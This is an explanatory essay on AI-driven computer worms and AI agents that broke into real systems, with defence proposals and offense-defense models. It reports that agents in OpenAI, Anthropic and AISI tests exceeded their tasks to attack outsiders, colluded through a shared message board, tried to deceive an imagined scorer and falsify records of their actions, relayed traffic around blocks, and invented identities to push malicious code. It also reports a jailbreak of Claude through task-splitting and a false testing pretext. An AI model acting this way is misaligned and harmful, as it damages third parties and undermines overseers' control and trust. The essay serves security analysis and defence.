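Guan and colleagues write on their website that patching can stop a traditional worm but not theirs. "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this," Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, said in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). He added that such a system was not currently feasible.

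The paper itself makes a narrower claim, that patching one flaw closes one way in and leaves the others open. The Toronto team's list of planted weaknesses supports this. On 10 of the 33 machines, the way in was a published software flaw, so a patch would have closed it. On five more, a patch would have denied the worm an administrator's control but not entry, and the worm does not strictly need that control to copy itself. The other 18 machines had no published flaw to patch, and they account for 178 of the worm's 337 successes.

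Patching alone would therefore have left most of this network open. But Papernot's stronger claim doesn't follow, because defenders can stop an outbreak from growing even if many flaws remain. Administrators have also known for decades that they should fix the remaining weaknesses by changing factory passwords, closing services that need no login and correcting unsafe settings.

Reactions from outside the team varied widely. Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit organisation for AI security, called the result "bigger than Mythos in my view" in Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026). He was impressed that an ordinary open-weight model could persistently search a network for bugs. That was the surprising part, but the worm looked for already known kinds of weakness, which is much easier than what Mythos Preview did.

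Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, was less impressed, calling the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. (The headline quotes another academic, Tom Vazdar.) Agee thought even basic monitoring could have flagged some of the worm's activity. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University called the claim that it could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", since people could always have said the same of malicious software. The University of Toronto had made almost the same claim in its headline, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*.

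Security practitioners mostly sided with the sceptics. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet said in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that AI worms are not a new kind of risk. He expects attackers to use AI first for separate parts of an attack, such as phishing or choosing an exploit. He also argued that a worm would spread less easily in real company networks than in the laboratory, because real networks are messy, with old systems and inconsistent settings. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security saw the same mess as a reason for concern, because a worm that exploits carelessness would get in through forgotten machines and exceptions to the rules.

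Wilkes has the stronger argument here. Disorder stops a worm whose author assumed a particular configuration, but the Toronto worm examines each machine before deciding what to do. Agee's objection is harder to answer. We can learn almost nothing from the experiment about networks that somebody monitors, and many companies monitor theirs. The experiment is more relevant to small organisations with old machines and no security staff.

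*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, in its August assessment, similarly treats the Toronto result as stronger evidence of adaptation than of an ability to operate in secret. It adds that defenders can still block the worm's paths by segmenting networks, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating machines and patching.

### What the researchers propose

Guan and colleagues do not suggest giving up on patching. They want defenders to patch faster, and they recommend several other measures alongside it.

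One defence is to use monitoring software that looks for the worm's behaviour instead of its code. The prototype contacted other machines through unusual ports, added its own login keys and tried the same passwords across many machines. Guan and colleagues warn that a future worm could avoid this behaviour or use its administrator access to delete the records of it.

Wilkes suggests looking for signs that may be harder to hide, such as unexpected use of a GPU. He also recommends planting fake passwords that raise an alarm when anyone tries them. Fake passwords seem well suited to catching the Toronto worm, whose copies share the passwords they find, though a more cautious worm might learn to avoid passwords that are too easy to find.

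Large transfers are another sign of a worm, because one that installs its model on each new victim has to move many gigabytes. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's view that such a worm cannot both spread quickly and stay hidden. Air and colleagues are less hopeful, because companies that work with AI move large models around every day and Palisade's copies used several methods of transfer. Anthropic's argument is stronger for an ordinary office, where nobody has a reason to send a language model to another machine.

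Defenders can also attack their own networks first. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and repair weaknesses. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the work, told Scientific American that the attacking and repairing uses of AI are "mirrors of each other". They differ in one respect, because an attacker needs only one weakness that works, while somebody has to check that each repair does not break anything. The Toronto team therefore also asks for automatic testing of patches and for better forecasts of how long a patch will take, so that operators can compare that time with the speed of a worm.

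Barriers inside the network are probably the most useful measure. The researchers describe their flat network as a worst case and say that even basic segmentation would have substantially limited the worm. They also recommend zero trust, an approach that verifies every request for access, even if it comes from inside the network. On five of the 33 machines, the only planted way in was a password from elsewhere on the network, so using different passwords would have closed it. Segmentation might also hamper the worm's reasoning, since an infected machine without a GPU needs a route to a machine with one.

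Guan and colleagues did not test any of these defences, and by December 2026 nobody appeared to have published a test of their worm against an actively defended network. They have promised to release the simulated network, but not the worm, so that other researchers can test defences on it. They also want independent experts to review how such experiments are contained, and want anyone testing whether a model is dangerous to use a good harness. Earlier evaluations had given small models simpler tools and concluded that they posed little threat.

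## AI agents that broke into real systems

Break-ins in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how AI agents perform against real organisations with defenders. A spy agency apparently ordered the first. In the others, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI attacked outsiders because this looked like a way to finish the task. None of the attacks was a worm, though some had features that would make a worm harder to stop.

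### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on about thirty organisations. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing it and closing the accounts involved.

Human operators chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. They got around its refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling it that it was helping a security company test defences. Claude then explored the networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. The operators intervened at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that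 Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

That figure is less informative than it sounds, because a person who makes six important decisions may contribute more than a model that carries out thousands of routine steps. By the same measure, the Slammer worm did all the work of spreading itself.

Outside researchers also objected that Anthropic published no network addresses, file fingerprints or similar traces, so other defenders could not look for the same attackers in their own records or check the account. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get models to do what they wanted so much more reliably than everybody else could. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or had presented public information as secret.

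The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so the campaign is weak evidence that the model could discover new vulnerabilities. It is better evidence that the model could adapt, because it had to find its way around each network it entered. Unlike a worm, Claude ran only on Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic could cut the spies off by closing their accounts.

### How OpenAI's agents found one another

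The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no human operator. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret piece of data called the flag. According to the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. In some of these, the flaw could not give an attacker the flag.

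Each agent worked in its own sandbox without access to the Internet, but all could fetch software packages from a shared store called Artifactory. In May, agents in an earlier training run had found they could leave notes for one another there. By the end of that month, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the Internet, and on 26 June others gained administrator control of Artifactory.

After the damaged store failed on 4 July, OpenAI shut it down and set up a clean one. It resumed testing on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. Late the next day, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in the new store, and used a folder's name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

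METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI for a total of six days, with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

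The agents soon began to divide the work. The one that had started the message board handed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. On 9 July this second agent issued about a fifth of the assignments on the board. Agents agreed on words for claiming a job or telling others to stop. Some agents with almost no budget left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results, so that the others could learn from them.

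METR thinks the agents achieved things as a group that no single agent could have. But they also duplicated work and got into conflicts, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### What they wanted

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

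Hugging Face thought the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, according to the timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues to how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. METR's explanation is more convincing because METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from their actions.

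The transcripts were so long that METR left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out dishonest analysis. It took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and was allowed to remove confidential details.

On either account, the agents did not set out to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. But METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. At least one refused after concluding that another agent's datasets were malicious.

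### Two days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the Internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got one of the company's servers to disclose private files. At about 16:00 UTC another agent got a server to run its commands. The agents combined leaked credentials, previously unknown flaws and specially prepared datasets that Hugging Face's systems processed.

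Less than 13 hours after running their first command, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets and copied four private collections of source code. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face later reconstructed some 17,600 of their actions. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

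OpenAI's agents found at least three zero-days in Artifactory alone and turned them into working attacks without human help. This is much stronger evidence that AI agents can find new flaws than the Toronto experiment, whose worm found none.

The agents also adapted when something blocked them. After the July outage, OpenAI withdrew the shared credential that the agents had used and closed the routes it knew about. Within a day of the restart, agents had another way to exchange messages. The research model had some practice, because OpenAI had trained it while the earlier board was running. When Hugging Face rejected requests from OpenAI's network, agents relayed them through a server they had hacked elsewhere.

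The agents were less impressive at anticipating the defenders. Many worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found successful small-scale tests of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. But wherever the agents explained why, they were trying to fool the imaginary scorer, not a person. They did encrypt much of what they sent through Hugging Face, and one disguised a malicious change to the company's code with an innocuous description. When the company finally locked them out, a competent human intruder would have realised that somebody had noticed, but one agent took the error for an overloaded server and decided to wait until it recovered.

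### How the defenders noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the break-in, which had begun on a Saturday. The company locked the agents out on Monday 13 July, a little under two days after they first ran a command on its servers. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

To analyse the attack, Hugging Face had to show a language model thousands of malicious commands. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the safeguards on commercial models unexpectedly blocked its requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Anthropic later used in its test with household devices, and says that it then did in hours what would usually take days.

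By then most of the attackers had gone. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but does not know which one. Hugging Face therefore expelled only the agents that remained, and nobody knows how well it would have done against all 700.

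OpenAI had more warning but took longer to respond. At the end of May, some of its staff saw agents using the message board and reaching the Internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which investigators traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July others found that somebody had taken control of Artifactory. Even then, the leaders responsible for such incidents did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

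Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attackers had accessed its data. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking its own systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because somebody had used them in the attack. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

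It took OpenAI about twelve days to learn what its agents had been doing since they got back onto the Internet on 8 July. Unlike the victim of an ordinary attack, OpenAI was running the attacking agents on its own computers and had a written record of their reasoning, often in very plain terms. Such a record is of little use during an attack if nobody examines it until afterwards.

### Why it was not a worm

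The agents installed a small control program on the hacked servers, which picked up commands from a public dataset every five seconds and left the results there. The program did not break into other machines by itself, and the models never copied themselves to Hugging Face. This made the attack closer to a botnet than a worm, with AI agents in place of the human operator.

The attack was easier to stop than a worm would have been. When the agents' runs ended at OpenAI, most of the activity at Hugging Face ended too, and OpenAI could later restrict access to the research model. If the agents had installed copies of an open-weight model on the servers they captured, as Palisade's agents did in the laboratory, neither step would have been enough to stop them.

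The knowledge the agents had gained was harder to remove. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys and tools that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator control. They did not have to discover a flaw or keep a program running there. Nothing had copied itself, but each agent could start from what the others had left behind.

Schneier asked how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab", and why nobody was charging OpenAI under the law used to convict Morris. One difference is that Morris meant his program to spread, while OpenAI tried to contain its agents, though it did so badly. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police when its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI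 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the warnings in May and June make it hard to blame the attack on bad luck alone.

OpenAI stresses that it had switched off safeguards that its customers' models have. In early experiments after the attack, the harness and instructions from its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. This is encouraging for people who use those products, but it doesn't help against an attacker who runs his own model and wants it to break in.

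### Other tests that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally, had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. Some of the tests took place as early as April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

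Shai-Hulud used the same channel on npm, but there is no known sign that this package published itself from the machines that installed it. It reached all 15 machines from one place, so it was not a worm. The case adds little to what is known about finding flaws, because such a package does not need one. The delay of about three months between the earliest of these tests and the announcement is more worrying.

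AISI had a similar incident in the same week, while testing seven models on a hacking exercise on simulated networks. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given the agents Internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

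In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public, who was also suspicious, opened the code in a sandbox, where it could do no harm.

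This agent came closer to anticipation than any of OpenAI's, because it noticed that the maintainer had become suspicious and tried to repair its story. But it did so only after being challenged, and the maintainer was not fooled.

AISI's agents also cooperated, but on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for using the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these.

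The actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed on the morning of the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where Internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. It had taken days to notice because it had no system for monitoring the agents while they worked. It has promised to build one.

The exercise was partly to blame. In several runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond its task, much as OpenAI's agents had faced impossible tasks. But AISI points out that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

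METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by the big AI companies' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases also include escapes from tests, invented results and actions that the user did not want, so the total is a poor guide to how often agents break into other people's computers.

AISI's agents did not copy themselves either, so this was not a worm. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the project's next release. The code would have become a worm only if it had then used those people's accounts to add itself to other projects, as Shai-Hulud did.

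## Can defence hold against a smarter attacker?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face found new flaws and changed their methods when something blocked them, but they did not copy themselves. People were worrying about programs that would do all three before any program could. *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat*, an early forum post, imagines a virus that reads the programs on a computer to find out how they handle data from the Internet and how to take control of them. The virus would not have to be intelligent in any other way. The post asks how much smarter than existing viruses it would have to be to do as much harm as a planet-wide electromagnetic pulse.

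Another forum post, *neural program synthesis is a dangerous technology*, suggests how such a program might come about, and advises readers to expect "robot flu, not robot uprising". The program might learn by trial and error from partial successes, such as getting a long reply from its target. Trial and error would be hopeless if it learned only whether an attack had finally worked. With feedback from partial successes, every machine it infected could help to improve it, until it was finding flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

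### The pessimistic argument

An attacker needs only one way in, so defenders have to protect every machine. An attacker who also finds flaws before they do, attacks each machine differently and plans for their response could defeat patches, signatures and emergency measures.

Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron made this case in October 2025, in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They thought attackers had long had the advantage and that AI agents threatened to "tip the scales completely". An agent doesn't have to beat human experts at everything, because an advantage in speed, scale, scope or sophistication is useful by itself. It could also look for new flaws during a break-in instead of relying on ones found months before, and OpenAI's agents did so nine months after the essay appeared.

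A worm needs only one weak machine to enter a network, but it keeps spreading only if each copy breaks into more than one other machine, on average, before somebody removes it. The claim that an attacker needs only one success is therefore half true. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists it as an advantage for attackers, but also lists an advantage for defenders, which is that attackers must get through every layer of defence.

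### More ways in, at a lower speed

In the notation used for Code Red, this means c·s (the machines tried per hour times the vulnerable share) must exceed the removal rate μ.

Suppose there are twenty possible weaknesses, and every machine in a company has a 10 per cent chance of having each one, independently of the others. A worm with one attack can infect 10 per cent of the machines. A worm that can exploit all twenty fails only on a machine that has none of them, so

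s = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Patching now seems almost futile. Fixing one weakness everywhere may stop the first worm completely, but it only reduces the second worm's share from 88 to 86 per cent. To get that share down to 10 per cent, the company would have to cut the proportion of its machines with each of the twenty weaknesses from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

But devising a separate attack for each machine takes time, as the Toronto experiment showed. Suppose the simple worm tries to infect ten machines an hour and the adaptive worm spends five hours on each machine. The last two rows of the table show where the outbreak levels off if defenders clean machines without fixing the weaknesses.

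| | One attack | Twenty attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Machines tried per hour (c) | 10 | 0.2 |
| Vulnerable share (s) | 10% | 88% |
| New victims per hour at the start (c·s) | 1 | 0.18 |
| Average removal time needed to stop it | 1 hour | 5.7 hours |
| Machines infected if removal takes 5 hours | 8% | none |
| Machines infected if removal takes 10 hours | 9% | 38% |

Defenders who take five hours to respond eliminate the cleverer worm but not the simple one. If they take ten hours, the cleverer worm infects four times as many machines as the simple one. Adaptation is therefore most dangerous to organisations that respond slowly.

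The adaptive worm grows faster than the simple one only if its extra attacks slow it down less than about ninefold. In this example, it could spend no more than 53 minutes on each machine, instead of five hours. This limit offers little protection, because faster chips and better models would both shorten the time. A worm could also try a quick attack first and use slow reasoning only where that fails.

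The figure of 88 per cent depends on the weaknesses being independent, which they probably are not. An administrator who never changes factory passwords probably neglects updates too. Suppose half the machines are well run and have a 1 per cent chance of each weakness, while the other half have a 19 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, but only 58 per cent of machines are now vulnerable to the worm with twenty attacks. In the extreme case, the same tenth of the machines have all twenty weaknesses, so the extra attacks do not let the worm infect any more machines.

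Machines also depend on one another, which helps the worm. The Belfer Center paper says that information stored on one computer can help an attacker get into the next. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, reports that in 2017 WannaCry infected 90 per cent of the systems at the telephone company Telefónica. In the same year NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data, infected 90 per cent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70 per cent of those at the Ukrainian post office, according to the study.

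Both worms did this without a language model. A company's computers tend to share software, administrators and sometimes passwords, so one good method can work on nearly all of them. Adaptability may matter more when a worm spreads between organisations that run their machines differently.

### The case for the defenders

Schneier was more hopeful in 2018. He argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, published on Schneier on Security, that defenders were losing because they depended more on human work. Attackers could launch attacks by computer in milliseconds, but defenders needed people, who are slow and get bored, to tell real attacks from false alarms. He therefore expected AI to help both sides, but defenders more.

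The argument that AI saves defenders work was a good one for detection, and a language model did flag the break-in at Hugging Face. It is weaker for repairs, which somebody still has to approve and install. AI also saves attackers work, such as writing each new version of a worm by hand, as people did with Conficker.

Defenders also have the advantage of owning the software, so they can search it for flaws before release, when no attacker has a copy. Once they repair a flaw, attackers can never use it again on the repaired machines, as Schneier stressed in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, 2026). If the number of flaws is finite, defenders could in principle find nearly all of them.

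Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens as both sides search harder. Let a system contain N flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are the numbers of flaws that each can expect to find. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

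The number of zero-days an attacker has is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of them the defender has missed. In a system with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker has nine zero-days on average, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has only nine, and if each finds all 100, it has none. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in a border and a large enough one covers it all.

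For simplicity, they assumed that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. Dropping the first and third assumptions did not change the basic pattern. If both sides use similar tools and so find the same flaws, the defender benefits. Halstead and Righetti are less sure that both sides will find the same flaws, since people can use different models and give them different instructions.

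New flaws are a bigger problem, because defenders must find flaws faster than programmers add them. In 2026, Schneier thought AI-written software was generally full of vulnerabilities. He expected it to improve, but his optimistic scenario depended on five unknowns, including this one.

The model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which is far too optimistic because repairs are slow. Maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic's programme reported. If the same share were repaired in the model, an attacker would have about 80 usable flaws, rather than nine, when each side had found 90. Even nine could be enough, because a worm needs only one flaw of the right kind in a popular program.

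It is also optimistic to assume equal effort. If the attacker finds 90 flaws and the defender finds 10, the attacker has 81 zero-days, but if those numbers are reversed, the attacker has one. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access to powerful models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, although defenders still have to fix the flaws they find.

### How long the dangerous period might last

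Halstead and Righetti expect AI to help attackers at first, mainly because it can speed up writing exploits and patches much more than installing the patches. They think it plausibly takes two weeks to three months for 90 per cent of users of popular software to install a patch. They expect better models to increase the risk of worms during that time unless there is a deliberate effort to shorten it. Defenders should start to benefit after six to twelve months, as software that its makers have tested with AI replaces older versions. Halstead and Righetti consider the longer-term effect ambiguous.

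Others expect a similar course. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, thinks finding flaws will eventually help defenders more than attackers, but predicts a difficult 2026 and 2027 because patches reach machines slowly. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect defence to win "eventually, probably", after perhaps a few years of constant hacks.

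A dangerous period of a few years seems more realistic than a single one of weeks. Halstead and Righetti's period begins with each release of a more capable model, so if these releases come every few months, one period may start before the last has ended. Their patching estimate also covers widely used software, whereas Schneier and Raghavan include cars, refrigerators and electrical transformers, which may never get a patch.

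The harm depends on who gains the ability. Halstead and Righetti define an elite exploit as one that needs no action by the user, runs code with high privileges and works against widely used software. In a survey that ended in January 2026, they asked experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop one within three months. Two estimation methods suggested the risk from data-damaging worms would rise three- to fivefold. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so these numbers are rough. The typical respondent thought a four-month head start for defenders would reduce the risk, but others doubted it would be long enough.

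Halstead and Righetti also point out that attacks can become easier without becoming more common. Suppose AI helps a few intelligence agencies find more exploits, but those agencies have no wish to release a worm. If AI also helps defenders repair flaws, the risk could fall. Open-weight models make a fall less likely because they also reach people who do want to release a worm. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released large worms. Defence did catch up in that period, but only after the damage from many major outbreaks had persuaded companies to improve their security. The hackers then mostly stopped.

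### Defences that have to predict the attacker

A signature works only if the next attack resembles an earlier one. Behavioural monitoring relies on a weaker assumption, that an intruder will do something unusual on the network. The Belfer Center paper argues that this reverses the usual burden, because the intruder has to blend in perfectly while the defender needs to notice only one mistake.

Repeated attempts help a worm get in, but the Toronto worm failed about 44 times per run, and each failure would have given defenders a chance to notice it. If each failure had a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, independently of the rest, at least one would have done so in 90 per cent of runs. An attacker who anticipates the monitoring will make fewer attempts and imitate the normal work of each machine, which slows the worm down.

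Someone then has to act on the alarms, and there may be too many to handle. A system that wrongly flags one computer in a thousand each day produces ten false alarms a day in a company with 10,000 computers. The company can make the system less sensitive, but the system will then miss more attacks. The company also has to retrain the system whenever employees change how they work.

Halstead and Righetti think that modern monitoring may notice a machine that scans the network or sends large numbers of packets, even if the worm uses a zero-day. This should help most against fast worms like Slammer. Against slow ones, the defender needs a better idea of what to look for, and a smart attacker can buy the same monitoring product and practise on it. If the product uses a language model, the attacker can also try prompt injection, which means planting deceptive text in the data the model examines.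 Schneier counts this among the biggest unknowns because it is unclear whether anyone can ever fully prevent it.

### Defences that restrict every attacker

Other defences do not depend on guessing what the attacker will do. Suppose a company divides its network into groups of 20 machines, with no connections between groups. A worm that starts in one group can infect only those 20 machines, even if it exploits flaws nobody else knows about, can break into every machine it reaches and is never detected.

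Real networks are never divided so cleanly. Someone has to send updates to every group, so at least one machine can reach them all, and a smart attacker will look for it. Even complete disconnection leaves ways in. Stuxnet reached the Iranian plant on the computers of outside technicians who programmed the plant's equipment. The Belfer Center paper warns that people who find the barriers inconvenient will make their own unmonitored connections, while everybody else believes the network is isolated.

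*Defense Against The Super-Worms*, a forum post, proposes replacing the worldwide network with smaller ones. Links between them would carry only messages about the size of a tweet, so a worm could not move its language model across. This might delay a worm that needs many gigabytes, but Slammer took up only 404 bytes, and a worm made of text could be even shorter. The post's proposal to disconnect power plants and water systems from the public Internet is sounder. A reader replied that the people responsible for those plants should decide, because they know the details.

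Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent buffer overflows, including those nobody has found, so they are a good defence against an attacker who is better than the defender at finding flaws. A proposal from 2025 called for rewriting 100 million lines of code in Rust by 2030. But a program written in a safe language can still check permissions wrongly or accept a stolen password, and more than half of the machines in the Toronto experiment had no published software flaw.

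Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, doubts that specifications will ever cover everything an attacker can use. An attacker might learn a secret by measuring how long a verified program takes to run, or break into an unverified program beside it and attack from there. Verification is probably best for small, critical pieces of software, such as the code that isolates programs on the same machine from each other.

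Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist, also suggests having AI build millions of slightly different versions of a program. An exploit that works on one version might fail on most others. If it worked on only one version in a hundred, s would fall a hundredfold for a conventional worm. An adaptive worm could adjust its exploit to each version, but this would take time and reduce c. Any mistake in their shared specification would still affect every version.

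Offline backups limit what a worm can destroy, though they don't stop the worm itself. Halstead and Righetti report that NotPetya nearly wiped all the data of the shipping company Maersk. A backup of one of the servers that control access to the company's network survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before. Deliberately keeping a copy disconnected gives the same protection without relying on luck. However, backups don't help against theft, and a restored machine still has the flaw that let the worm in. An attacker who plans ahead can also damage the data slowly, so that the backups contain the damage too.

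Devices that nobody can update are the hardest to protect. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting refrigerators, thermostats and industrial controllers behind a strict firewall that does receive updates. They also recommend giving each part of a system only the access it needs. This is old advice, and it is useful against a smarter attacker because nobody has to find the flaw in the thermostat before the attacker does. However, the firewall may have flaws too, and the Witty worm attacked security software. Many households also have no one who would set up such a firewall or keep it updated.

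The answer depends on the defender. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five scales for measuring the balance between offence and defence, from a single system to the whole of cyberspace. A bank with a well-segmented network could hold out against a worm that infects millions of home routers. But those routers could then attack the bank together or disrupt the connections it depends on.

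### Worms that repair machines

Madhavapeddy makes a more radical proposal for the hundreds of millions of devices that cannot easily be upgraded. AI models would write beneficial attacks that break into vulnerable devices and protect them. Machines throughout the network would receive an alert about a new flaw and use these attacks to protect their neighbours within seconds. He calls these "antibotty" networks, after antibodies, and argues that nothing slower could overtake a worm that infects most of its targets in about a minute.

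Someone tried a simpler version in August 2003. The Welchia worm got into Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted any copy of Blaster it found, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Its author programmed it to remove itself in 2004. But its search for more computers flooded networks with traffic, and it restarted machines without asking their owners. Many administrators had to clean up Welchia as well as Blaster.

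AI could avoid some of Welchia's mistakes, for instance by generating less traffic when it searches for vulnerable machines. The main difficulty would remain, because a protective worm has to act within seconds, which leaves almost no time to test its repair. Devices that nobody maintains also behave the least predictably. Madhavapeddy mentions pacemakers among the devices that AI might inoculate, and a faulty repair to one could kill someone. An attacker might also take over the system and use it to spread malware.

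The law is another obstacle, as the volunteers who fought Conficker found. After Madhavapeddy published his proposal, Justin Cormack told him about a maintainer whose widely used program had a flaw on millions of devices. The maintainer wanted to repair the devices remotely and was able to, but a lawyer advised that this would be illegal.

Legislators could change the law, for example to allow emergency repairs under a court's supervision, but a less intrusive approach would be better for most devices. With the owner's permission, a home router could examine the other devices in the house and block dangerous traffic to the vulnerable ones, without breaking into any of them. This would keep the fast local response that Madhavapeddy wants, and the owner could undo a mistake by changing a setting.

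### From infected machines to physical control

Some people respond to the worst fears by arguing that infecting many machines does not give an attacker useful control over the physical world. Stuxnet reportedly ruined about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, but its creators could not use it to run the nuclear programme. They also needed detailed knowledge of one plant. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, analysed the costs and benefits of the operation and concluded that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks.

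An agent could study each plant after breaking in, which weakens this reply somewhat. A later version of Mythos Preview sometimes completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial network, but nobody was defending that network. A real plant has staff who may notice strange behaviour and switch to manual controls, and an attacker cannot run tests on its equipment without risking discovery.

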